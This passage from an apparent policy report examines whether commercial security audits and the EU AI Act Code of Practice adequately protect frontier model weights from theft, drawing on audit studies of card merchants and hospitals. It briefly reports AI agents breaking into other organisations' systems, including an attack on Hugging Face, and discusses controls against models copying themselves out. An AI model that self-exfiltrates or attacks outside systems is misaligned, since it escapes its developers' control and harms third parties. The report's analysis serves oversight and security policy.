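A developer that lists weight theft as a risk faces a different problem, because the standards were written for ordinary computer systems. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation published a comparison of SOC 2, ISO 27001, the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists and several catalogues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It assessed them only for a data centre with one owner and one tenant, used solely to train frontier models. This keeps the analysis manageable, but many real sites differ. A developer that rents part of a building, or also serves customers from it, has further problems that the comparison doesn't cover.

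Ordinary defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, as do the SOC 2 suggestions, which list firewalls and other boundary systems. But most traffic in a training cluster stays inside it, because thousands of processors constantly exchange partial results. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes one fast network linking the processors within a rack and another linking the racks. The Foundation found that traditional ways of dividing a network and inspecting its traffic are much less useful in training clusters. An intruder inside the cluster may therefore be able to move around with few security checks in the way.

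Every large data centre also has a management plane, a second set of controls for its administrators. It includes baseboard management controllers, small computers attached to servers that let an administrator operate a machine remotely, even when its main system is off. An attacker who takes over this layer may be able to spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation recommended treating the management plane as one of a company's most sensitive networks, with hardened access and, where possible, isolation from everything else.

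The hardware is also harder to trust. Processors, network cards and switches all run firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, and a flaw in any of it can undermine the defences above it. SOC 2 requires a company to assess and manage the risks from its suppliers. An ordinary company that dislikes a supplier's answers can switch to another, but only a few companies make the most important AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, adds that AI data centres currently depend on some components made in China. It recommends that governments map these dependencies and move the supply elsewhere, which no single developer could do to satisfy an auditor.

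Long training runs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model so far, so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. An auditor may be pleased to see plenty of backups in an ordinary company, where they are a sign of good management, but in a training data centre each extra copy is another one an attacker could steal. An attacker who alters a checkpoint could also corrupt the model trained from it. The Foundation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover who may access checkpoints or how to ensure that nobody has changed them.

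Attacks on a computing cluster are also hard to detect and stop. Monitoring tools that work in an office may be unable to keep up with the amount of data moving through a cluster, and stopping the cluster to investigate is expensive. If a training run uses 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each, pausing it for three days costs about $2.9 million, before counting the delay to the product. A security team with an ambiguous alarm will feel pressure to let the run continue. Companies and auditors also lack a shared vocabulary for events such as theft of weights or poisoning of a training run, which makes it harder to write and test a response plan.

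The remaining gap is in protection against emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that computers give off while they work. A skilled spy close enough to the equipment can sometimes recover information from these signals. The Foundation found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection outside classified sites. RAND's SL4 includes protection against the simplest attacks of this kind, which RAND's scale treats as necessary against states.

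The Foundation wrote that the standards have proved effective in the environments they were designed for, and that many of their controls remain directly applicable and even foundational. The standards fall short in the parts of a training data centre that have no counterpart in an office, where developers must either treat the site as a traditional data centre or improvise. Improvised defences may be excellent, but the developer has no accepted way to prove this to a customer, which makes it harder to be rewarded for building them.

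The NIST draft may eventually help, because Guo and Tomlinson intend it as groundwork for guidelines. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It deliberately leaves out the supply chain, staff, buildings and power systems, which a related project is meant to cover, so it does not address some of the Foundation's gaps.

### Five of RAND's measures compared with the audits

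The table shows whether SOC 2 and ISO 27001 include five measures from RAND's higher security levels. "Required" means a company could hardly pass without the measure for the systems in scope. "Optional" means the text suggests the measure, or has a broader control that could include it, but a company could pass in other ways. "Absent" means neither the requirements nor the suggestions describe the measure, although a company could still add it and ask the auditor to test it.

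| Measure | RAND level | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting staff access to the weights | SL3 | Required, but with no limit on numbers | Required, but with no limit on numbers |
| Insider-threat programme | SL3 | Optional | Optional |
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | SL4 | Absent | Absent |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Absent | Absent |
| Completely isolated network for stored weights | SL5 | Optional | Optional |

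Restricting access to model weights reduces both ordinary and catastrophic risks. It stops a disgruntled employee from taking the weights to a competitor, and it leaves a foreign state with fewer people to bribe or hack. SOC 2 requires companies to grant access based on people's roles and to consider limiting it to what they need. Annex A of ISO 27001 has similar controls, and a developer would probably struggle to justify excluding them. But if 400 researchers each have a documented reason to access the weights, the developer can probably pass either audit without reducing that number.

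Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought so large a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the conflict with narrow software interfaces, which would let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. An audit gives the company a list of who has access, but doesn't help it decide whether 400 people or 30 should have it.

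The standards include many parts of an insider-threat programme. AICPA suggests background checks, confidential reporting lines and monitoring for unauthorised actions by authorised people. Annex A includes screening job candidates and monitoring systems. A company could build a serious programme from these, but it could also pass an audit with a standard background check and some automatic alerts, which a trained spy with a clean record would have a good chance of getting past.

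A limit on how fast data can leave works because frontier models are large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than eleven days, even if the thief used the whole connection. SOC 2 requires a company to restrict the movement of information to authorised users, and AICPA suggests software that blocks unauthorised transfers. But an attacker who controls the machine may be able to switch that software off, which is why RAND puts the most critical protections at SL4 into hardware. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Standards writers usually wait for practitioners to agree, which makes the measure's absence from the audits easier to defend.

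Vetting investors addresses people who might gain influence over the company without having access to its systems. AICPA's suggestions on background checks cover employees, contractors and suppliers' staff, and the screening control in Annex A covers people who come to work for the organisation, so neither applies to a shareholder with ties to foreign officials.

Both standards include network separation, so an isolated network is compatible with them, but a developer can satisfy an auditor with far less. RAND's SL5 includes both isolation and rules that would stop even authorised people from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* attempts to turn that level into detailed requirements.

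The balance in the table depends on which five measures it uses. If they had come from SL2, most of the rows would probably have read "required" or "optional", since guarded data centres, supplier reviews and regular handling of vulnerabilities all have counterparts in the commercial standards. In its report on algorithmic insights, RAND likewise found that the measures at its lower levels align closely with industry best practice, and thought most frontier developers might already have them. For the higher levels, RAND draws on other standards. Its benchmark for SL5 is protection equivalent to what the US government requires for some of its most secret intelligence.

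A comparison of texts also cannot show what any company does, with or without audits. The system description and test results in a SOC 2 report, and the statement of applicability behind an ISO certificate, would reveal more, but companies seldom publish them. An outsider who had these documents for several successive years could see whether a developer had added controls the standards did not require, and whether it stopped adding them after it passed.

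## What the EU AI Act and US state laws require on security

A SOC 2 auditor checks a company against objectives that its own management chose. Legislators can choose the objectives instead. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable AI models to secure them because of the harm the models could do to the public. If developers can meet that duty with the measures an ordinary auditor already checks, they could stop there, as they could after getting a certificate. If they have to protect a model against whoever might realistically steal it, the law creates some of the demand for security that is absent in the missing-buyer account.

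### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets separate cybersecurity duties for two kinds of product. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 55 applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are models that can do many tasks and whose most advanced capabilities could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security.

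The first duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 is well suited to a case where a fraudster slips false repayment records into the training data for a bank's loan software so that his associates look like safe borrowers. It is less suited to the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy a model without changing how it behaves.

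The second duty, a single clause in *Article 55*, requires a provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider whose model was stolen could breach this duty even if the theft broke no promise to any customer and so might not be a problem in a SOC 2 audit.

One company can owe both duties, for instance if it develops a frontier model and also sells a recruitment tool built on it. But the EU has postponed the Article 15 duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Article 55, which matters more for catastrophic risk, already applies.

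An engineer can't tell from the words "appropriate" and "adequate" how many colleagues may have access to the weights. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in both provisions. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that passage doesn't mention cybersecurity.

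### How a vague duty becomes a list

EU law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one receives a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it complies with the legal duties, as far as the standard covers them, unless someone shows that it doesn't.

For the loan software, a standard might require the bank's supplier to record a digital fingerprint of each training file and check the file against it before training begins. An assessor can verify that in an afternoon, but would have to decide what "appropriate" means before checking for it. Under Article 42 of the Act, a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme can also create a presumption that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The certificate could therefore partly settle a legal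 duty, which would make it harder to convince a manager that the company should do more.

Until a harmonised standard exists for Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with it, which is a weaker benefit than a presumption of conformity. The Commission published the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter and, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, wrote it for roughly 5 to 15 companies.

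Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists less paperwork and more legal certainty among the benefits of signing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that even for companies that don't sign, the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives they propose.

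### Which attackers a developer has to stop

Commitment 6 of the Code requires a developer to secure its models well enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. The developer largely decides what "acceptable" means. It defines tiers of risk, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and justifies the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before it proceeds with developing, selling or using the model.

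The developer must also write a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. It must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The requirement doesn't explicitly mention foreign states.

The first two groups are close to the attackers in RAND's SL3. The intelligence services of SL4 and SL5 are covered only if they count as "expected", and the text doesn't specify who has to expect them. A small developer might reasonably argue that no foreign intelligence service is interested in its model. That argument is harder for a frontier developer, because its goal must take account of what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. For example, a company that tells investors its next model will transform warfare would have difficulty convincing the AI Office that no army would want a copy.

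An earlier draft of the Code seems to have been stricter than the final version. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, publishes a template for companies' safety frameworks. The August 2025 edition (METR, 2025) follows the final Code and refers readers to an older version based on the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). What appears to be that older version includes a commitment to meet at least RAND's SL3, with stronger security for riskier models. The final Code has no such minimum and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with.

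This change affects the crowding-out claim in two opposite ways. It removed one reason for developers below SL3 to improve their security, but it also removed a level that managers at developers already at SL3 could have cited as proof that they had done enough.

The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are publicly available, presumably because a thief could download the better model. It also lets developers phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable. That is sensible if they forecast capabilities well, but if a model turns out much stronger than expected, someone may steal it before the stronger protections are ready.

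### The listed measures

An appendix to the Code lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Any SOC 2 auditor would recognize many of the measures, such as multifactor authentication, email filters, prompt software updates and a team that responds to alarms.

Other items deal with model weights. A developer has to keep a register of every device and location that stores them, which would help with the stray checkpoints that ordinary standards neglect. It has to encrypt stored weights, keep the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory for legitimate use. Where appropriate, it should also use confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running.

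The appendix also covers models as possible insider threats. Its measures include isolating a model from other systems so that it can't copy itself out, and checking training data for signs of tampering. These measures are specific to catastrophic risks, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 has an equivalent for models that act against their developer.

The table compares the list with the five RAND measures that served earlier as a test of the commercial audits.

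| Measure | RAND level | In the Code's list |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting staff access to the weights | SL3 | Yes: only people who need it, with a check at least every six months, but no maximum number |
| Insider-threat programme | SL3 | Largely: background checks, training and tests of staff integrity |
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | SL4 | In part: limits on output rates are an example, but needn't be in hardware |
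| Vetting of investors | SL4 | No |
| Completely isolated network for stored weights | SL5 | No |

The Code therefore goes further than the audits on insiders, but its list has fewer entries from about the level where RAND's state attackers begin. The Security Goal likewise names attackers only up to that level and leaves the rest to the developer.

### Is the Code a checklist?

Unlike a pure checklist, the rules let a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The developer must justify the change in its Model Report, a document it gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. For example, the register of devices is meant to account for every copy of the weights, and a developer that keeps its only copy in one guarded vault might do that with much less paperwork.

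Completing the appendix's 25 items isn't necessarily enough, either, because the Code requires measures that meet the developer's Security Goal, "including" those in the appendix. Suppose two developers complete all 25. The first has named only criminals and insiders as attackers, and can make a decent case that it has met its goal. The second has also named foreign intelligence services, so it must explain in its Model Report how measures such as email filters and background checks would stop them. It probably can't, so it needs stronger defences. Naming more attackers therefore creates more legal work, and a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to name fewer.

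The main protection against that advice is the requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. The AI Office could ask the first developer why theft by a state would be acceptable, and the developer would need an answer even though its goal didn't mention states. On paper, the Code is an outcome-based standard with a checklist as the minimum. Whether developers do only the minimum in practice depends on how hard the AI Office questions those who stop there.

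The Code handles the organisation of risk management differently from security. Measure 8.1 requires a developer to divide responsibility for risk among its board, executives and auditors, and the AI Office presumes that a developer has done so if it follows four listed arrangements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) turned this measure into a detailed checklist, on the grounds that it needed clarification most. Commitment 6, which covers security, contains no similar presumption. If companies and officials come to want the same clarity about security, a future harmonised standard may provide it, which would make a ceiling on security efforts more likely.

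These organisational rules may still help the people who want better security. One of the four arrangements makes an executive who doesn't also run research or products responsible for monitoring risk. The board must also check that those responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power. Under the Code, a security chief who wants to restrict researchers' access to the weights would have a formal route to the board that doesn't depend on her record with auditors, though the board may not agree with her.

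### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th, so the earlier date is more likely.

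The European Commission's security questions to AI developers addressed the right danger. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that it wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. A SOC 2 report alone would have left much of that question unanswered. She said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

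The requests followed a summer in which AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is modest evidence against a ceiling, since the regulator didn't accept the first documents it received. But the incidents probably made the regulator more demanding than it would be in a year without them.

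If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures. Fines for deficient safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which could pay for many security engineers, though the company will also consider how likely it is to be fined. Reports up to early December 2026 describe requests for information but no fines.

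One reason for doubt is the AI Office's capacity. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that the office had about 125 staff for all of its work. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said it needed more resources and technical staff. The article also reported that the EU had waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders. Judging whether a data centre could withstand an intelligence service takes rare skills, and an office without them may find it easier to check off the 25 items than to make that judgment.

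The other doubt is whether the rules cover models that haven't been released. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argued that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this and says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend.

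The dispute matters a great deal for theft, because a spy's best target may be a model still in training. The Code covers the "entire model lifecycle" and devotes much of its list to unreleased weights. But if the members of parliament are right about the Act, a developer that hasn't signed the Code might have no legal duty to protect a model while it is being trained.

There is a related gap in incident reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a thief or the model itself copies the weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported.

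### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also concerns catastrophic risk but leaves more to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages such risks, and must comply with it. Among other subjects, the framework must cover how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law prescribes no security level or list of measures, but the framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice.

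The developer thus sets its own standard, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't meet it. As with the Security Goal in Europe, this gives developers some reason to promise less, because a company that promises protection against foreign states and falls short risks a lawsuit that it could have avoided with a more modest promise. But customers, journalists and rivals can compare the published frameworks, and a company may not want to have the weakest.

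SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of these security practices. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but the company chooses the third parties and decides what they examine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so each developer writes its own framework and the state holds the developer to it. New York is also adding a specialised office within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Its staff could compare frameworks and notice when one company's plan is much weaker than the others, even if they can't order the company to strengthen it.

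Illinois' SB 315 also puts security duties on frontier developers. In any of the three states, the value of an outside audit would depend on what the auditor had to decide. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will review access to the weights every quarter. An auditor who only checks compliance with the framework will ask for the year's four reviews and, if they exist, report no problems. An auditor who has to judge whether the framework is adequate might object that 400 people still have access. The first kind of audit could easily produce a ceiling effect, because the company earns a credential by meeting a standard it set for itself. The second kind is less likely to, but it requires auditors who understand foreign intelligence services and a standard for judging those auditors.

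### From legal texts to conduct

None of these laws allows a developer to treat a commercial certificate as sufficient protection against catastrophe. That weakens one version of the ceiling claim, in which managers believe the certificate is all anyone requires of them. But the text of the laws doesn't show that managers have read them that way or changed any budget as a result.

Companies' published policies also don't show whether compliance work displaces security work. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected passages from leading developers' public documents relevant to each measure in the Code's third draft. These passages can show that a company has already promised something similar to what the Code requires, but not whether engineers built it or would have built more without the paperwork.

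The Model Reports could reveal much more. A signatory must describe in them its Security Goal and all its security measures, and attach any available reports from outside security reviewers. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why. Like successive SOC 2 reports, successive Model Reports would show whether a developer kept adding defences or stopped at the 25 items. The AI Office receives them almost unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary that leaves out anything that might help an attacker.

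## Tests and statistical studies of audited security

No outsider has yet been able to follow a frontier developer's defences through several years of Model Reports, so the studies in this section cover online shops, hospitals, a city government and listed companies. These organisations had to pass audits or obey security rules, and researchers could check how secure they were. The studies measure common breaches and everyday flaws, such as lost laptops and badly configured websites, and none of the organisations was guarding anything comparable to the weights of a frontier model.

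### What a payment card certificate lets through

Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands require every business that handles card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A typical online shop shows its bank that it complies by filling in a questionnaire about itself and passing a quarterly remote security scan. An auditor may also need to visit, but only if the merchant has more than a million card transactions a year.

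Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building a working online shop with 35 planted flaws and signing it up with six commercial scanning services. A scanner could in principle find 29 of the flaws from outside, and the industry's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it can pass. After the first scan, the researchers repaired only what the service insisted on, then asked for another scan to get the certificate. They withheld the services' names because some services forbid customers to publish test results.

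| Service | Price per year | Approved by the card industry | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

Some of these failures are understandable. A scanner working from outside has trouble finding a login form that lets an attacker slip commands into the database, and none of the six services found either of the two that the researchers had planted. But all six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the industry's guidelines, that is grounds for failing a shop, yet only two services made the researchers close it.

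Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's system and costs a sixth as much. A shop owner who only wants the certificate can get it for $250 with 15 flaws still in place. He has little reason to pay $2,190 for a scan that gives him more to repair, because his bank receives a pass either way.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 live shops. Of these, 86% had at least one flaw that should have ruled out certification, and 43% had two or more. The 86% figure overstates the danger, because by far the most common flaw, a missing check on scripts loaded from other websites (63% of shops), takes an attacker some effort to exploit. Other flaws were more basic. For example, 169 shops let visitors stay on an unencrypted connection, and 59 left a database open to the internet.

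None of the 288 shops from the top of a popularity ranking had an open database, compared with 27 of the 105 from the bottom. All these shops faced the same standard, so something else, probably money and skilled staff, made the difference.

The researchers assumed that the live shops had passed a scan, since banks demand one, but some banks may never have looked at the results. They also didn't test on-site audits. Above all, they had no comparison group of shops not subject to the standard, so nobody can tell from their results whether the shops would have been more or less secure without it. Diversion is unlikely here, because a shop that passes an easy scan has spent very little time on it. A ceiling effect is more plausible, and Rahaman and colleagues warned that a certificate may give merchants a false sense of security, but they didn't ask merchants what they believed.

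### What stays insecure under perfect compliance

A stricter scan would only enforce the standard as written, and the standard itself may have gaps. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such gaps by reading three American standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax data, PCI DSS, and part of the rules for the electricity grid. They listed what could still go wrong if an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more.

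They found 148 problems. For instance, the tax rules require an inventory of computers but don't require anyone to compare it with the computers the organisation bought, so an intruder's machine could be listed as legitimate. PCI DSS applies only to the part of a network that holds card data, so a company with no security anywhere else could pass.

The tax rules also required staff to change their passwords regularly, although research had shown that this leads people to write the new ones down near their desks. Stevens and colleagues concluded that organisations might have made a better decision without the rule. Compliance did direct harm here by forcing organisations to follow bad advice, but this isn't crowding out in any of its three versions.

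Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere, and rejected three. The confirmation rate probably doesn't hold for the full list, because the researchers prioritised the problems they considered most dangerous. The study also depends on organisations treating the standards as checklists. All four experts had seen auditors do so, but an organisation can still do more than an auditor's checklist requires.

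Two of the experts worked for New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for the city's departments, and their experience is useful evidence on diversion. Early in 2018, three tax-data auditors came to inspect a network with about 150 users. Preparing for them occupied several technicians and the eight-person compliance team (five employees and three consultants) for about four months. If the team did nothing else in that time, it spent about 32 person-months preparing, not counting the technicians' work.

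Yet the same organisation went well beyond the standard. A board reviewed every request to change a system, including requests to install software, and an automatic monitor raised an alarm whenever a new device joined the network, which dealt with the inventory problem. So an audit can take up a lot of staff time even at an organisation that shows no sign of treating the standard as a ceiling. What the technicians would otherwise have done in those four months is unknown.

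*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples, from organisations in essential services such as electricity, health care and payments that added their own measures to fill gaps in the required programmes. Some of the gaps were real and others only perceived, but in both cases the organisation had decided that the requirements weren't enough. These cases rule out a universal ceiling effect, but they don't show how many other organisations did only what was required.

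### Hospitals under regulatory pressure

Researchers need records of security investments and breaches from many similar organisations to test whether required security works as well as voluntary security. American hospitals nearly meet this need because detailed data exist on the security products they use and the law requires them to disclose breaches.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared hospitals' security investments before a breach with those made in response to one, and examined whether outside regulatory pressure changed the results. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, gives the sample as 2,386 hospitals over five years. Early investment was associated with fewer breaches, but the association was weaker under regulatory pressure. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary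 investments have more impact than involuntary ones, which is the closest any of these studies comes to the crowding-out claim.

Their estimates are more favourable to regulation than their conclusion suggests. In one version of the analysis, they measured investment in money. The table uses the coefficients from that version to calculate a hospital's breach rate relative to that of a hospital with neither early investment nor regulatory pressure. The calculation assumes that the hospitals are otherwise alike and made no investments in response to breaches.

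| Early investment (units in the model) | Relative breach rate without regulatory pressure | Relative breach rate with regulatory pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Each unit of early investment lowers the breach rate by about 4% without regulatory pressure and by less than 1% with it, which is the weakening Kwon and Johnson reported. But hospitals under pressure start from a much lower breach rate and keep that advantage until early investment reaches about 48 units, so a hospital that has invested little is far better off with the regulation.

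There are two possible reasons why the next dollar would achieve less. Hospitals may choose more suitable products when nobody is telling them what to buy, or regulation may already have made them fix the easy problems, leaving less for further investment to do. Critics of compliance could cite the first explanation, but the second would mean that the rules had worked.

The weakening is also a borderline result, since on the rounded figures it is less than twice its standard error. Hospitals that invest early may simply be better run. Kwon and Johnson corrected for self-selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Regulatory pressure is also different from an audit. The study measured how well investments prevented breaches, so it offers no evidence on whether hospitals gave up other security work to comply.

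*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), used data from 243 hospitals and divided them by how mature their security operations were. Better compliance significantly improved actual security at the immature hospitals but had no effect at the mature ones.

Breaches may also affect compliance, since they may expose failures that make a hospital less compliant, or make its managers feel less compliant. Kwon and Johnson therefore estimated the effects in both directions at once, and found that breaches did reduce compliance at mature hospitals. But they measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it, and respondents may overrate themselves.

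These results partly match the earlier example of a pass/fail badge. The immature hospitals improved, like the weak firm, but the mature ones, unlike the strong firm, didn't get worse. A frontier developer with its own team of security specialists is probably more like a mature hospital than an immature one. If so, an ordinary audit would probably do little to help or harm its defences against common breaches.

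### Owning security products and using them

Hospitals can buy the same security products and use them very differently. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) used the theory of symbolic adoption to study why more security technology didn't reliably mean fewer breaches. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* covers more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many types of security technology each hospital had, from antivirus software to fingerprint readers.

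They sorted the hospitals statistically into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over the years. They called one group substantive adopters, meaning hospitals that had built security technology into their daily work, and the other symbolic adopters, meaning hospitals that had it mainly for appearances. The technology reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters, and only after some time. The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and religious hospitals, and to belong to smaller hospital groups.

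Nobody visited these hospitals to check whether their security was symbolic. The method used the breach records to form the two groups, so it is not surprising that one group has a worse record. The finding that traits such as size and ownership predicted a hospital's group is more informative. But a small, old hospital may suffer more breaches because it can't attract skilled staff, even if none of its security is symbolic.

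The breach counts are also uncertain. When a hospital group had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it against every hospital in the group, reasoning that most of them shared a patient index. They found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. The yearly total jumps from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and falls to 37 in 2007, perhaps because a few breaches at large groups were counted many times.

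If the interpretation is right, the delay matters for judging audits. A hospital that installs a monitoring system for an auditor may see no benefit until its staff have learned to use it, so a researcher who looked only at the year of installation could count the money as wasted.

### When the law rewards one measure

To test whether rewarding one kind of security work draws effort away from another, a researcher needs a rule that rewards one protective measure but not related ones. Many American states had passed such a rule by 2008. Their laws required organisations to tell customers when their data were lost, unless the data were encrypted, meaning scrambled so that only someone with the key can read them.

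Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied hospitals from 2005 to 2008, by which time 57% used encryption software. Encryption was not associated with fewer publicised data losses, contrary to their expectation. Hospitals with encryption had more publicised losses through insider fraud and missing equipment.

In one of their examples, a thief took a laptop from a nurse's car in Detroit in 2006. The laptop contained details of 28,400 patients. It was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

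Hospitals with the most tempting data might be the most likely both to buy encryption and to suffer losses, which would make encryption look harmful when it isn't. Miller and Tucker dealt with this by using differences between state laws, some of which make an exception for encrypted data. The exception gives a hospital a reason to buy encryption software that is unrelated to how tempting its data are. With this method, encryption was still linked to greater losses. In states whose laws had the exception but didn't apply to hospitals, Miller and Tucker found no extra adoption of encryption, which suggests that the exception itself had persuaded hospitals elsewhere.

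Reporting bias should have pushed the result the other way, because a hospital that loses encrypted data may not have to tell anyone. However, volunteers collected the data by following the news and requesting government records, so it covered only losses that somebody noticed and thought worth recording. In the survey, hospitals reported only whether they used encryption, not how much of their data it protected. Counting losses also gives a lost laptop with unreadable files the same weight as one whose files anyone can read.

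Miller and Tucker suggested that hospitals with encryption may have become less careful about who could see the data, and their staff less careful with laptops. They presented this as speculation because they had no measure of either kind of care. If they are right, encryption crowded out other precautions roughly as the theory describes. A comparable case would be an AI developer that is rewarded under a rule for encrypting stored weights and then does less to limit how many researchers can decrypt them.

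### Financial audits as predictors of breaches

Another way to judge an audit is to check whether companies that fail it later have more breaches. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors check the assessment. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) compared the results for 3,398 companies with 213 publicly reported breaches at 184 of them.

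The audits were almost useless for predicting attacks by hackers or malicious software, explaining only about 4% of the variation. They seemed to predict card fraud much better, but the data contained no more than 12 such cases. Westland also modeled the time between breaches and concluded that a good audit opinion was associated with about 8.5% more time before the next breach. That result deserves little weight because it was not statistically significant and the regression has the opposite sign from the conclusion. The model also explained only 0.66% of the variation, but the paper's text gives the figure as about two-thirds.

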